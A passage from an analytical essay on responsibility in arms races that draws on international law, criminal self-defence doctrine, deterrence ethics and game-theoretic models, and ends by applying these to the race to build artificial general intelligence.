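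Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had contributed to the emergency by breaking the treaty first. The Court did not examine this argument because it had found that Hungary's plea failed anyway, so the case does not settle whether a rival's contribution could ever restore the plea. The logic of the rule suggests that it could not, because one state's contribution does not cancel the other's, just as two people who start a fire together have both contributed to it.

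Czechoslovakia also claimed that it had to act. It warned in October 1989 that it would "be forced" to begin a substitute project if Hungary went on breaching the treaty. In October 1992 it dammed the Danube on its own territory and diverted most of the water. The Court ruled, by ten votes to five, that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to do so, despite Hungary's earlier breach. Each country therefore owed the other compensation, and the Court suggested that they settle by cancelling all their financial claims, since there had been "intersecting wrongs by both Parties".

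This is about as close as a court has come to saying that the complaints of two rivals cancel. But the court was proposing a financial settlement between the two rivals. If the diversion had harmed a fishing village in a third country downstream, the village would not have been a party to that settlement and would have kept its claim against both.

A and B have an easy legal defense. A state needs the plea of necessity only if it has broken an obligation, and building missiles usually breaks none. The Commission also says that Article 25 does not cover matters such as the use of force, where the rules already take necessity into account. So C could not take A to court merely for having a large arsenal. C is instead borrowing the law's reasoning that someone who asks an innocent party to put up with harm should not have caused the emergency.

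### Fighters who withdraw

Criminal law also gives people a way to regain a defence they have lost. Under *N.Y. Penal Law Section 35.15*, the initial aggressor in a fight cannot claim self-defence unless he has withdrawn and "effectively communicated such withdrawal" to the other person, who attacks him anyway. The section also denies the defence to people in a "combat by agreement" that the law has not authorized. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, only some jurisdictions let an initial aggressor regain the defence this way. California's standard jury instruction also lets people in mutual combat regain it if they tried in good faith to stop, made this clear to the opponent, and gave him an opportunity to stop too.

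In a symmetrical race, no one can show that either side was the initial aggressor, so mutual combat is the closer comparison. The comparison is inexact because A and B never agreed to race. Kant would reply that they are content to stay in a lawless condition, and he treats that contentment like an agreement. But a government that hates the race can deny that it is content.

In *People v. Russell* (1998), New York's highest court upheld the murder convictions of three young men who had fought a gun battle, two against one, at a Brooklyn housing project in December 1992. A stray bullet killed Patrick Daly, a school principal who was out looking for a pupil, and nobody could establish whose gun had fired it. The court reasoned that enemies who tacitly agree to a gun battle can be helping each other endanger bystanders even while they try to kill each other.

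The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code goes further in one respect. Under the code, a person who is justified in using force against an attacker is not justified in recklessly or negligently injuring someone else in the process. On this rule, A might have an excellent case against B and still have to answer to C for injuries caused by where it tested its warheads.

Withdrawal can be difficult to recognize. In the New York case *People v Caselnova* (2025), a man facing a group took his hand off his gun and held the hand out. The court thought this could be read as an attempt to withdraw. But he reached for the gun again while he was being punched, and later brandished it, and the court left it to the grand jury to decide who was the initial aggressor by then. Governments often make similar gestures, and a rival that sees one will also watch what the government does next.

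### The test of a conditional offer

Together, these rules suggest a test for rivals. A party that helped create a race may cite the race's pressure as an excuse to outsiders only if it credibly offered to stop if its rivals did, made sure they knew of the offer, and was refused.

The offer can be conditional because the law rarely requires people to risk their lives to keep a defence. The New York statute requires someone facing deadly force to retreat only if he knows he can do so with complete safety. A state that destroyed half its missiles while its rival kept building would take a much larger risk than the statute requires. But a state that has never asked its rival to stop can hardly say it had no alternative. The International Law Commission says that the "only way" in Article 25 covers what a state can do in cooperation with others as well as what it can do alone. It cites Russia's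 1893 ban on seal hunting in an area of the high seas, which was meant to save the seals from extermination. Russia called the ban provisional and told Britain it was willing to negotiate a longer-term agreement.

An offer counts only if the other side could sensibly accept it. A freeze that locks in the proposer's lead does not count, and neither does a promise that nobody can check. In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both made offers, but each offer required the other side to take the first serious risk.

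Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to meeting this standard in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials objected that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that a ban would be hard to verify. The first objection had some force at the beginning, but less as Gorbachev extended the moratorium. The second weakened in 1986, when he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. By this standard, the Soviet Union had a better excuse for its later tests than the United States had for its own, though it had no such excuse for the missiles it was still building.

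AI companies that say they would slow down if their competitors did are making the same kind of offer, and the same questions apply to it.

If A passed the test, it could plead necessity again, but it could not do whatever it liked to C. Article 25 still rules out seriously impairing an essential interest of the other state, and the Commission says the plea does not cover conduct beyond what is strictly necessary. In the Danube case, Hungary itself accepted that a successful plea of necessity would not have removed its duty to compensate its partner. A could therefore be right to test a warhead and still have to compensate C for damage to its fishing grounds.

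### Late entrants, innocent contributors and dangerous withdrawals

Suppose that D builds ten missiles after A and B have built two hundred each. D did not create the danger and could not end it by stopping. Under the Commission's threshold, D's contribution is probably peripheral, so D keeps its plea although A and B have lost theirs. This seems fair for the first ten missiles, but less so if D builds ninety more. The threshold also causes a problem if twenty countries build ten missiles each, because each can say that its share is trivial although together they have as many as A.

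Tribunals disagree about the threshold even when they are judging the same crisis. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, foreign investors brought claims over its emergency measures, and Argentina pleaded necessity. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators held that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another panel saw no serious evidence that they had. Almost every government has contributed something to its own emergencies, so whether the plea succeeds depends heavily on how much contribution the tribunal will accept.

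A contributor may also be blameless, since two peaceful governments can frighten each other into arming without either making a mistake. The Commission is more forgiving about blameless contributions when a state pleads *force majeure*, which covers events that make it materially impossible to comply. A state can still use that plea if it helped to cause the event unwittingly and in good faith. The rule for necessity is stricter because a state pleading necessity has a choice about what to do, and the Commission wanted to keep that plea narrow.

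C would understandably favour the stricter rule, since C is even more blameless than A. But losing an excuse need not mean deserving blame. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the dock was damaged when waves drove the ship against it. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. Similarly, a peaceful A that armed from reasonable fear might owe C compensation rather than an apology.

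Paul Robinson raised a deeper difficulty in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985). Suppose a camper carelessly starts a fire that is moving towards a village, and the only way to stop it is to burn a farmer's field. If the law denies him the defence of necessity because he started the fire, he can obey the law only by letting the village burn. Robinson would allow him the defence for burning the field but hold him responsible for starting the fire. By the same reasoning, A may be right to keep its missiles for now if scrapping them unilaterally would make war more likely and C would suffer in that war. But A must still answer for its part in getting everyone into this position, and for any chance to get out that it has since turned down.

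This seems to improve on the simple contribution rule. C has an interest in A not using today's danger to excuse the decisions that produced it, but no interest in A being left defenceless as punishment.

The worry that withdrawal may be fatal applies less to an offer than to an actual retreat, because A remains as well armed as before until B accepts. But an expansionist B may take an offer as a sign of weakness, and if A's missiles stand in an open field, inspectors who come to count them will also learn where to aim. A would then have good reason to propose some other form of verification. The California instruction similarly allows someone who starts a fight with his fists to defend himself without first trying to stop, if he meets deadly force so sudden that he cannot withdraw. In *People v Irizarry* (2021), a New York court asked who was the initial aggressor "with respect to deadly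 force", which is not always the person who threw the first punch. A state that had been competing by building border forts might keep its plea if its rival suddenly turned to nuclear missiles.

Both sides could also pass. A and B might each make an honest offer and refuse the other's because neither can check that the other has stopped. Both would then have an excuse to give C, but C would still suffer the fallout. C could ask little more than that they spend some of their missile money on verification.

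### Civilians as hostages

Nuclear rivals endanger each other's civilians more than anyone else. A's government threatens to destroy B's cities so that B's government will not attack, and B's government does the same to A. Henry Shue, Steven Lee and other philosophers have compared this with taking hostages, as Lee does in "Nuclear Deterrence as Hostage Holding," an essay drawn from his book *Morality, Prudence, and Nuclear Weapons* (1993). A hostage taker threatens one person to control another, and the person he threatens need not have done anything. Most people think hostage taking is wrong even if the hostage goes home unharmed.

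In the 1960s, the American theologian Paul Ramsey had offered a grimmer comparison, to a town that stopped all its traffic accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. The drivers would be very careful, and perhaps no baby would be hurt, but nobody would think this was a proper way to regulate traffic.

Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that nuclear deterrence can involve innocent people in this way. Kavka defines a "special deterrent situation" partly as one in which preventing an extremely harmful and unjust offence probably requires a party to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people. In his example, a nation knows that retaliating would punish the leaders who attacked it but would also kill millions of innocent civilians in the attacking nation and in others, and that the fallout and the ash blocking the sun might end the human race. The nation's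 threat to retaliate therefore makes hostages of people in countries that have no quarrel with anyone.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), pointed out that the comparison is weakest when it comes to daily life. Real hostages lose their freedom, and Ramsey's babies would suffer on the bumper, but the inhabitants of Moscow and New York went to work and took holidays, and many of them seldom thought about the missiles. Walzer did not conclude that deterrence was acceptable, but he thought people put up with it partly because it was so easy to live with. A defender of the hostage argument can reply that a person is still a hostage if the gunman is hidden and the victim is watching television. Using her life as a means of pressure would be wrong whether or not she notices.

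Another response is to stop aiming at civilians. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes that the United States target its adversaries' military forces and senior leaders rather than their populations, and that it refuse to threaten civilians even in reprisal for an attack on its own. This would answer much of the charge, because A would no longer be trying to influence B's government by threatening B's children. The children would still be in danger, because leaders and bases are often in or near cities and fallout spreads beyond the target. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* points out that people who reject mutual assured destruction as a policy may still have to live with it as a fact. Even so, there is a real moral difference between holding civilians hostage and endangering them because they live near a target.

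In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the American and Soviet governments agreed to leave their own people largely exposed to the other's missiles. American voters perhaps accepted this through their elected representatives. Soviet citizens had much less say, and the people of C had none.

### Whether outsiders are coerced or only endangered

The hostage argument shows that civilians are involved in coercion, but not that they are its victims in Nozick's sense, because the demand is made of their government. If B's missiles stop A's government from attacking, B has coerced that government by threatening A's civilians. Neither rival demands anything of C's people, and A and B would threaten each other just as effectively if C did not exist. C's people can complain that they are endangered, but calling them coerced adds nothing to that complaint.

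Rivals sometimes make demands of third countries. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Khrushchev warned Norway, Pakistan and Turkey that he might strike bases on their soil if the flights continued. These countries were American allies, not complete outsiders, but he was plainly trying to coerce them. A neutral government pressed to refuse a port to one side's submarines would be in a similar position.

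The United States did great harm to people in the Marshall Islands without making any such demand of them. On 1 March 1954 it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was far more powerful than its designers expected. The wind carried fallout to the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and to a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September. In April the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to have the tests stopped, or at least made safer. The United States, which administered the islands for the United Nations, defended the tests as necessary for security and continued them there until 1958. It was testing how well its bombs worked, and there was nothing it wanted the islanders to do that would have made the explosion unnecessary.

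Outsiders have, in some ways, a stronger complaint than a coerced rival. George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should pay for harm from risks that are greater than, or different in kind from, the risks their victims impose on them. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, so neither can object just because the other is on the road. Someone whose house is under a falling aeroplane was not endangering the pilot. Fletcher was writing about accidents, but his distinction fits an arms race rather well. A and B impose the same risk on each other, so each can answer the other's complaint with "so do you", but neither can give that answer to the people of Rongelap, who imposed no such risk on them.

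C's complaint has a limit, because almost everything governments do puts some foreigner at some small risk, and C can't forbid all of it. The risk from a race may be hard to measure, and defenders of deterrence would say that deterrence made a major war less likely and so protected C as well. If they are right, C has gained from the arsenals on balance, and its complaint is then about how the benefit was provided and whether there was a safer way. But A's government has a stake in the answer, and it seldom consults C.

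### Young's account of shared responsibility

Even if both rivals owe outsiders an answer, it may be unclear what to hold anyone responsible for. Over several decades, thousands of officials, engineers and voters made the decisions that produced the danger, and many of them acted reasonably. Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, addressed this kind of problem in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She was writing about poverty and sweatshops, so applying her work to arms races is again an inference.

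Young's main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when the building is sold. She wants to live near her work but cannot find anywhere affordable there, and the landlord of the one suitable flat wants three months' rent in advance. She may become homeless even though the landlords, the agent and her employer have all obeyed the law and treated her decently. Young calls this a structural injustice because it results from many people pursuing their own ends within accepted rules.

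Young thinks it is a mistake to look for the culprit in such a case. Courts use a "liability model" of responsibility, in which they identify the people whose acts caused a harm and blame them. She keeps this model but adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who takes part in the process that produces the injustice shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power, how far they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to organize with others.

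On this account, A and B need not first agree on who forced whom. Both take part in the race and have the power to change it, so both share responsibility for changing it. The account also covers people whom the contribution rule tends to miss, such as the late entrant D, firms that sell components to both sides, and allies who ask for protection. Even C may share this responsibility, since Young thinks victims of an injustice often have the greatest interest in ending it. Neutral governments, for example, pressed the nuclear powers to stop testing in the atmosphere.

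The usual objection is that this lets the strongest off lightly. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, argues that if Young will not blame people for the past, those who have such a responsibility and do nothing about it will escape blame, because each year's failure becomes part of the past. Maeve McKeown, in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), claims that powerful agents who could change an unjust structure but choose not to are blameworthy in a way that ordinary participants are not.

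The objection is especially strong for an arms race. Sandy's troubles come from a housing market that no one controls, whereas a few dozen people in two capitals can order missiles or stop ordering them. It would be grotesque to tell the islanders of Rongelap that they share responsibility with the government that bombed the next atoll. Young could reply that she never meant to replace the liability model where it fits, and that power is first on her own list. If a government has ignored a fair offer to stop, or never made one, C can say what it did wrong and when, and can blame it for that without knowing how the race began.

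## Whether each side would stop if the other did

A government that offers to stop arming if its rival stops is making a claim about its own preferences. If the claim is true, the government keeps building because of its rival's weapons. If it would keep building even after the rival stopped, those weapons may still make it less safe, but they are not the reason it builds.

### Two payoff tables

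Suppose A and B must each decide whether to hold at a hundred missiles or to arm, without knowing what the other has decided. Each government can rank four outcomes: both hold, it alone arms, both arm, or it alone holds. In the tables, 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst, and A's number comes first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to be the only one that arms:

| | B holds | B arms |
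|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding. A therefore arms in either case. So does B, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held. B's missiles have hurt A, which would have had 4 if B had held, but they didn't make A arm, because A would have armed without them.

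People often call an arms race a prisoner's dilemma to excuse the governments in it. Taken literally, the description implies that neither government would have held back even if it had known the other would.

In an assurance game, each government would rather that nobody armed than that it alone armed. Only the top two numbers change places:

| | B holds | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
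| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by holding if B holds, but still does better by arming if B arms. A's best choice depends on what B does, so A's minister is right to say that A armed because of B. B's minister is also right to say the same about A.

A has to choose before it knows what B will do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding. Holding is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding is better when *p* is more than one half. This calculation treats the numbers as measuring how much A cares about each outcome, so the threshold moves if the stakes change. Suppose holding alone would mean destruction, and we give it −8 instead of 1. A would then need to be about 91 per cent sure of B before it held, so it could sincerely prefer peace and still arm against a rival it thought very probably peaceful.

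A government with the preferences in the first table would also sign a treaty that neither side could break, because it prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming. But it would cheat if it could do so unseen. A government with the preferences in the second table would keep the agreement for as long as it trusted B to keep it. A conditional offer to stop, which outsiders may fairly ask for, therefore shows that a government would accept a deal, but not that its rival's arms made it build.

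The two governments may also have different preferences. If A has those in the first table and B has those in the second, A arms whatever B does, and B arms because A does. Both get 2, and each says it is arming because of the other, but this is true only of B. People have this pattern in mind when they say that an expansionist is racing against a security seeker, though the numbers don't show why A prefers to arm alone. It might want a province, or it might expect a friendlier B to turn hostile in ten years.

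### Richardson's equations

Real governments also decide how much to build, and they revise the decision as they go. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described this process in 1919 with a pair of equations. If *x* is A's stock of arms and *y* is B's, then:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In the first equation, *dx/dt* is the rate at which A's stock of arms grows. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, and a larger *k* means a stronger reaction. The term −*ax* slows A's buildup as its own arsenal grows, because arms cost money to maintain and taxpayers lose patience. The term *g* covers whatever would make A build even if neither side had any arms, such as an old grievance, an ambition, or a missile industry with political influence. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* play the same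 roles for B.

The two stocks settle at steady levels if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the combined drag on the two sides outweighs their reactions to each other. If *kl* is greater, each increase provokes a larger one, and the stocks grow without limit.

The following example is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *a* and *b* both be 2, and let *k* and *l* both be 1. Then *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1, so the race settles. Where it settles depends on the two governments' own motives:

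| A's own motive (*g*) | B's own motive (*h*) | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both motives are 3, each side ends up with 3 units of arms. B's arms and A's own motive each put an upward pressure of 3 on A's stock, and a drag of 6 balances them. Half of each side's arsenal is a response to the other side.

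When A's motive is 6 and B's is zero, A settles at 4 and B at 2. The total is still 6, but all of B's arms are a response to A's, and if A's motive disappeared, both stocks would fall to zero. In the symmetrical case, the race would continue without A's motive because B has a motive of its own, and A would keep 1 unit and B would keep 2.

In both cases the two governments react to each other with the same strength, since *k* and *l* are both 1. An observer who measured only those reactions would find no difference between the two sides, but could not conclude that both were equally the source of the arms race.

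In the lopsided case, A can still truthfully say that it built its fourth unit in response to B, because it would have had only 3 if B had stayed unarmed. But B has arms only because A does, so the extra unit that A blames on B ultimately results from A's own motive, through B's response.

The size of the arsenals also doesn't show whether each side would stop if the other did. Suppose both motives are 3 again, but arms are cheaper for A to maintain than for B, so *a* is 1.25 and *b* is 3.5. A again settles at 4 and B at 2, so stockpiles alone can't distinguish this race, where both sides have the same motive, from the one that A's motive alone keeps going.

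If the reactions outweigh the drag, the original motives may hardly matter. Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 2, each side has 10 units, and neither has any motive left except fear of the other. Each stock still grows at a rate of 10. Each government could truthfully say that the other's arms were driving its own, and finding out who had wanted the first missile would not help. No actual government could keep this up for long, as Wohlstetter argued about the half a million missiles.

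Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that Richardson's model has a more basic limitation, since its states react automatically and never decide anything. A large *k* might describe a government that has no other way to survive, or one that responds to every rival missile out of pride. The equations can describe how far B's arms respond to A's, but not whether B had a reasonable alternative, which a plea of coercion depends on.

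### When neither side knows what the other wants

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modeled two governments that choose whether to arm without knowing each other's preferences. Each government almost certainly prefers that neither arm, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which this small chance is enough to make both sides arm for certain.

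An invented example shows how the fear spreads. Imagine twenty equally common kinds of government, and suppose that no government can tell which kind its rival is. The first kind always arms. The second would rather not arm, but does so if the risk that its rival will arm reaches 5 per cent. The threshold is 10 per cent for the third kind, 15 per cent for the fourth, and so on up to 95 per cent for the twentieth. Since one government in twenty always arms, the risk is at least 5 per cent, so the second kind arms. That raises the risk to 10 per cent, so the third kind arms. The process continues until even the twentieth kind arms.

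Arming spreads only if each kind of government that arms leads the next to do so. If the third kind and all the later ones tolerated a 10 per cent risk, the first two would arm and the other eighteen would not. Two regions with equally few governments committed to arming could therefore have very different histories, depending on how many moderately nervous governments each contained.

If A and B are both of the twentieth kind, each arms because it expects the other to, and each can truthfully explain its buildup this way. Neither has to be hostile, and neither has misjudged the odds. It would be strange to call either a coercer, since each would gladly have chosen not to arm if it had known the other was of the same kind.

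Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can undo the result, even when nothing binds governments to what they say. This is surprising because a committed armer benefits from a trusting rival and so has reason to sound peaceful. In their solution, committed armers do pose as peaceful, but governments that only lean towards arming say so, which takes them out of the chain. The remaining governments can then accept the small risk of being deceived. If committed armers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls close to zero.

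A minister who says his country had no choice but to arm should be able to say what happened when it talked to its rival. The talks might have failed, or the rival might have been set on arming even if the minister's country stopped. But if the two never talked, the minister has not shown that mutual fear left them no way to stop.

### Rivals who can use their weapons

Fearon thinks models based on the prisoner's dilemma mislead because they assume that a government that holds back while its rival arms gets a low payoff but survives to play again. Many of these models repeat the game, and restraint lasts because each side can punish the other later by going back to arming. In a real race, a state that falls behind may be conquered and so be unable to punish its rival.

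In each period of Fearon's model, each of two states chooses whether to add a unit to its stock of arms, sees what the other has done, and then chooses whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If both states value conquest and find arms affordable, they build until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

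If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's strength to win, the two states stop building at 3 units each. At 2 units each, a state that added one more unit would have 3 against 2, which is enough to win. At 3 each, it would have only 4 against 3, which is not enough. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, they stop at 1 unit each. The race lasts longer as the required advantage shrinks, and it never ends if any advantage is enough.

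At 2 units, neither of these states would stop if the other did, because each would use the other's pause to get ahead and attack. At 3 units, both would stop. Their aims are the same at both levels, so a government that refuses to stop early in a race may still stop later. Fearon concludes that arms control could not hold these states below the stable level, though he allows that it might help them come down from a higher one if conditions changed. It might also provide monitoring. Because *m* partly reflects how much a state can build before its rival notices, inspectors who reduce that head start lower the level at which both states can safely stop.

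The results change when only one state is greedy. The other state, the security seeker, arms only to prevent an attack, and the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it will not be able to use. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so the outcome depends partly on chance. But if they reach a stable peace, the security seeker has at least as many arms as the greedy state. With one set of values that Fearon tries, in 98.6 per cent of cases the security seeker builds once and the greedy state never builds.

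In that outcome, "their arms cause ours" is false, because the greedy state has no arms. The security seeker's government could more accurately say that its neighbour's aims caused it to arm, since it would have built nothing if the neighbour had not wanted its territory. If it could show this, it would have a good reply to anyone who inferred from the missile count that the better-armed side must be the aggressor.

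The lopsided example from Richardson's equations gave the opposite result, because the side with its own motive had twice as many arms as the other. The models differ because Richardson's *g* adds to A's arsenal whether or not the arms are useful, whereas Fearon's greedy state wants arms only for what it can take with them. Fearon notes that real greedy states may build large armies for domestic reasons. He also finds that when both states are greedy, the one that can build faster usually ends up with more arms. The relative size of two arsenals is therefore weak evidence of what each government wanted, unless one also knows why each values weapons and what they cost it.

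### An experiment with an AI race

It is hard to observe what a government would have done if its rival had held back. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put a similar choice to people recruited online. They paired the participants, and each played a company developing a technology.

In every round, both companies chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points, and the two shared the prize if they tied.

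The winner could still lose all their points in a setback. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 90 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 per cent chance of a setback.

The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Their general appetite for risk, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices either. People in a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe more often than people in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

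The results most relevant to arms races come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round (coefficient 0.86). In a fuller model, participants who had just played Safe themselves had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it (coefficient 0.64). In the researchers' registered model, which gives each pair its own starting point, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

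The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was significant only when the analysis controlled for their first-round choice (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

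The experiment gives some evidence that people answer a rival's risky move with one of their own. It can't show that the rival's move caused the response, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because each choice also depends on everything both players did before. Everyone also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many people would have chosen Unsafe without competition. The rules gave them good reason to choose it, since Unsafe paid better in every round whatever the rival did, and a single Unsafe round was enough to beat someone who never chose it. The harm also fell only on the person who took the risk, whereas the harm people fear most from a real AI race would fall on everyone.

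### Which game the AI race is

That shared danger is central to a dispute about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Those who think stopping is impossible often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Others think it is, or could become, an assurance game.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) gives a formula for telling the two apart. In its model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Let *F* be what AGI is worth to the country that develops it first and *S* what it is worth to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm of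 *c*.

If the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*), but accelerating also brings an expected harm of *c*. If the gain is greater than *c*, the country accelerates whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, each country would stay at the baseline if the other did, and the game is an assurance game. With invented values of 100 for coming first, 20 for coming second and 0.25 for *x*, the gain is 20. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm is 10 and an assurance game if it is 40.

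Despite its title, the paper does not claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. But in either game, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to. The model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to cause all the harm, so a country that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, uses a similar model to argue that the danger is already great enough for a country to stop if its rival does. In the model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If somebody builds it, everyone faces some chance of doom. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. For a country whose rival has paused, building alone is then a bad bet if the chance of doom is above 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold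 falls to 1 per cent.

The essay replies to a writer who had objected that a country which pauses while its rival secretly builds a well-behaved superintelligence would be helpless. It answers that how bad losing is does not affect which game the countries are in. This is correct, but it leaves out how much trust they need. With a 20 per cent chance of doom, and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a country does better to pause if it is more than 44 per cent sure its rival will pause, assuming losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, it must be more than 71 per cent sure. Both are assurance games, but the race is much harder to leave in the second, and the essay itself says that "the hard part is verification and assurance."

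Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to carry a high risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

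In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to dissuade a racer by revising the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side initially gets 3 if both hold, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds alone. They lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, partly because faster development leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain the power to dominate everyone else. A rival might steal or sabotage the leading system, and a narrow lead might not be enough.

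Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with payoffs of 3, 3, 1 and 0, but this is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Even a slight doubt that the rival will hold therefore favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend to the order of the payoffs and not their size, but the tie is part of the order. They could break it by subtracting the danger of fast development from the payoff for racing alone, as Abraham and colleagues do. That payoff would then fall below 3, making the game an assurance game.

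Their other, better argument is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, either by frightening it or by convincing it that mutual restraint is hopeless. The country may then cite the rival's programme, which it helped to bring about, as the reason for its own. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

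Scholars also disagree about how much winning is worth. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon, whose model of arming appears above, argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or protect itself completely against them. If so, even a country with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and coming second would be less terrible than many racers fear. But in another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks the winner will take everything will still believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

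In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when pausing superintelligence development would serve a country's own interests. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Their model gives a winner that raced a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, compared with zero for a winner that paused to work on safety. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win.

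In one of the cases they plot, the winner takes everything and the countries are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires. If two evenly matched countries are in this position, the formulas give the following results:

| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Races whatever the other does |
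| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Pauses if the other pauses, and races if the other races |
| More than about 8.9 times | Pauses whatever the other does |

The last row has no counterpart in the RAND model, where a country that holds back alone does not reduce the danger even if it wins. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, such a country has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and the world is safe if it does, so its restraint lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12. Much of the disagreement between the two models is about whether one country's caution can reduce the danger while another is reckless.

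Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite experts' open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government safety institutes. This is evidence that people are worried, but it doesn't show where any government would place itself in the table, because a government could found a safety institute and still value winning above everything else.

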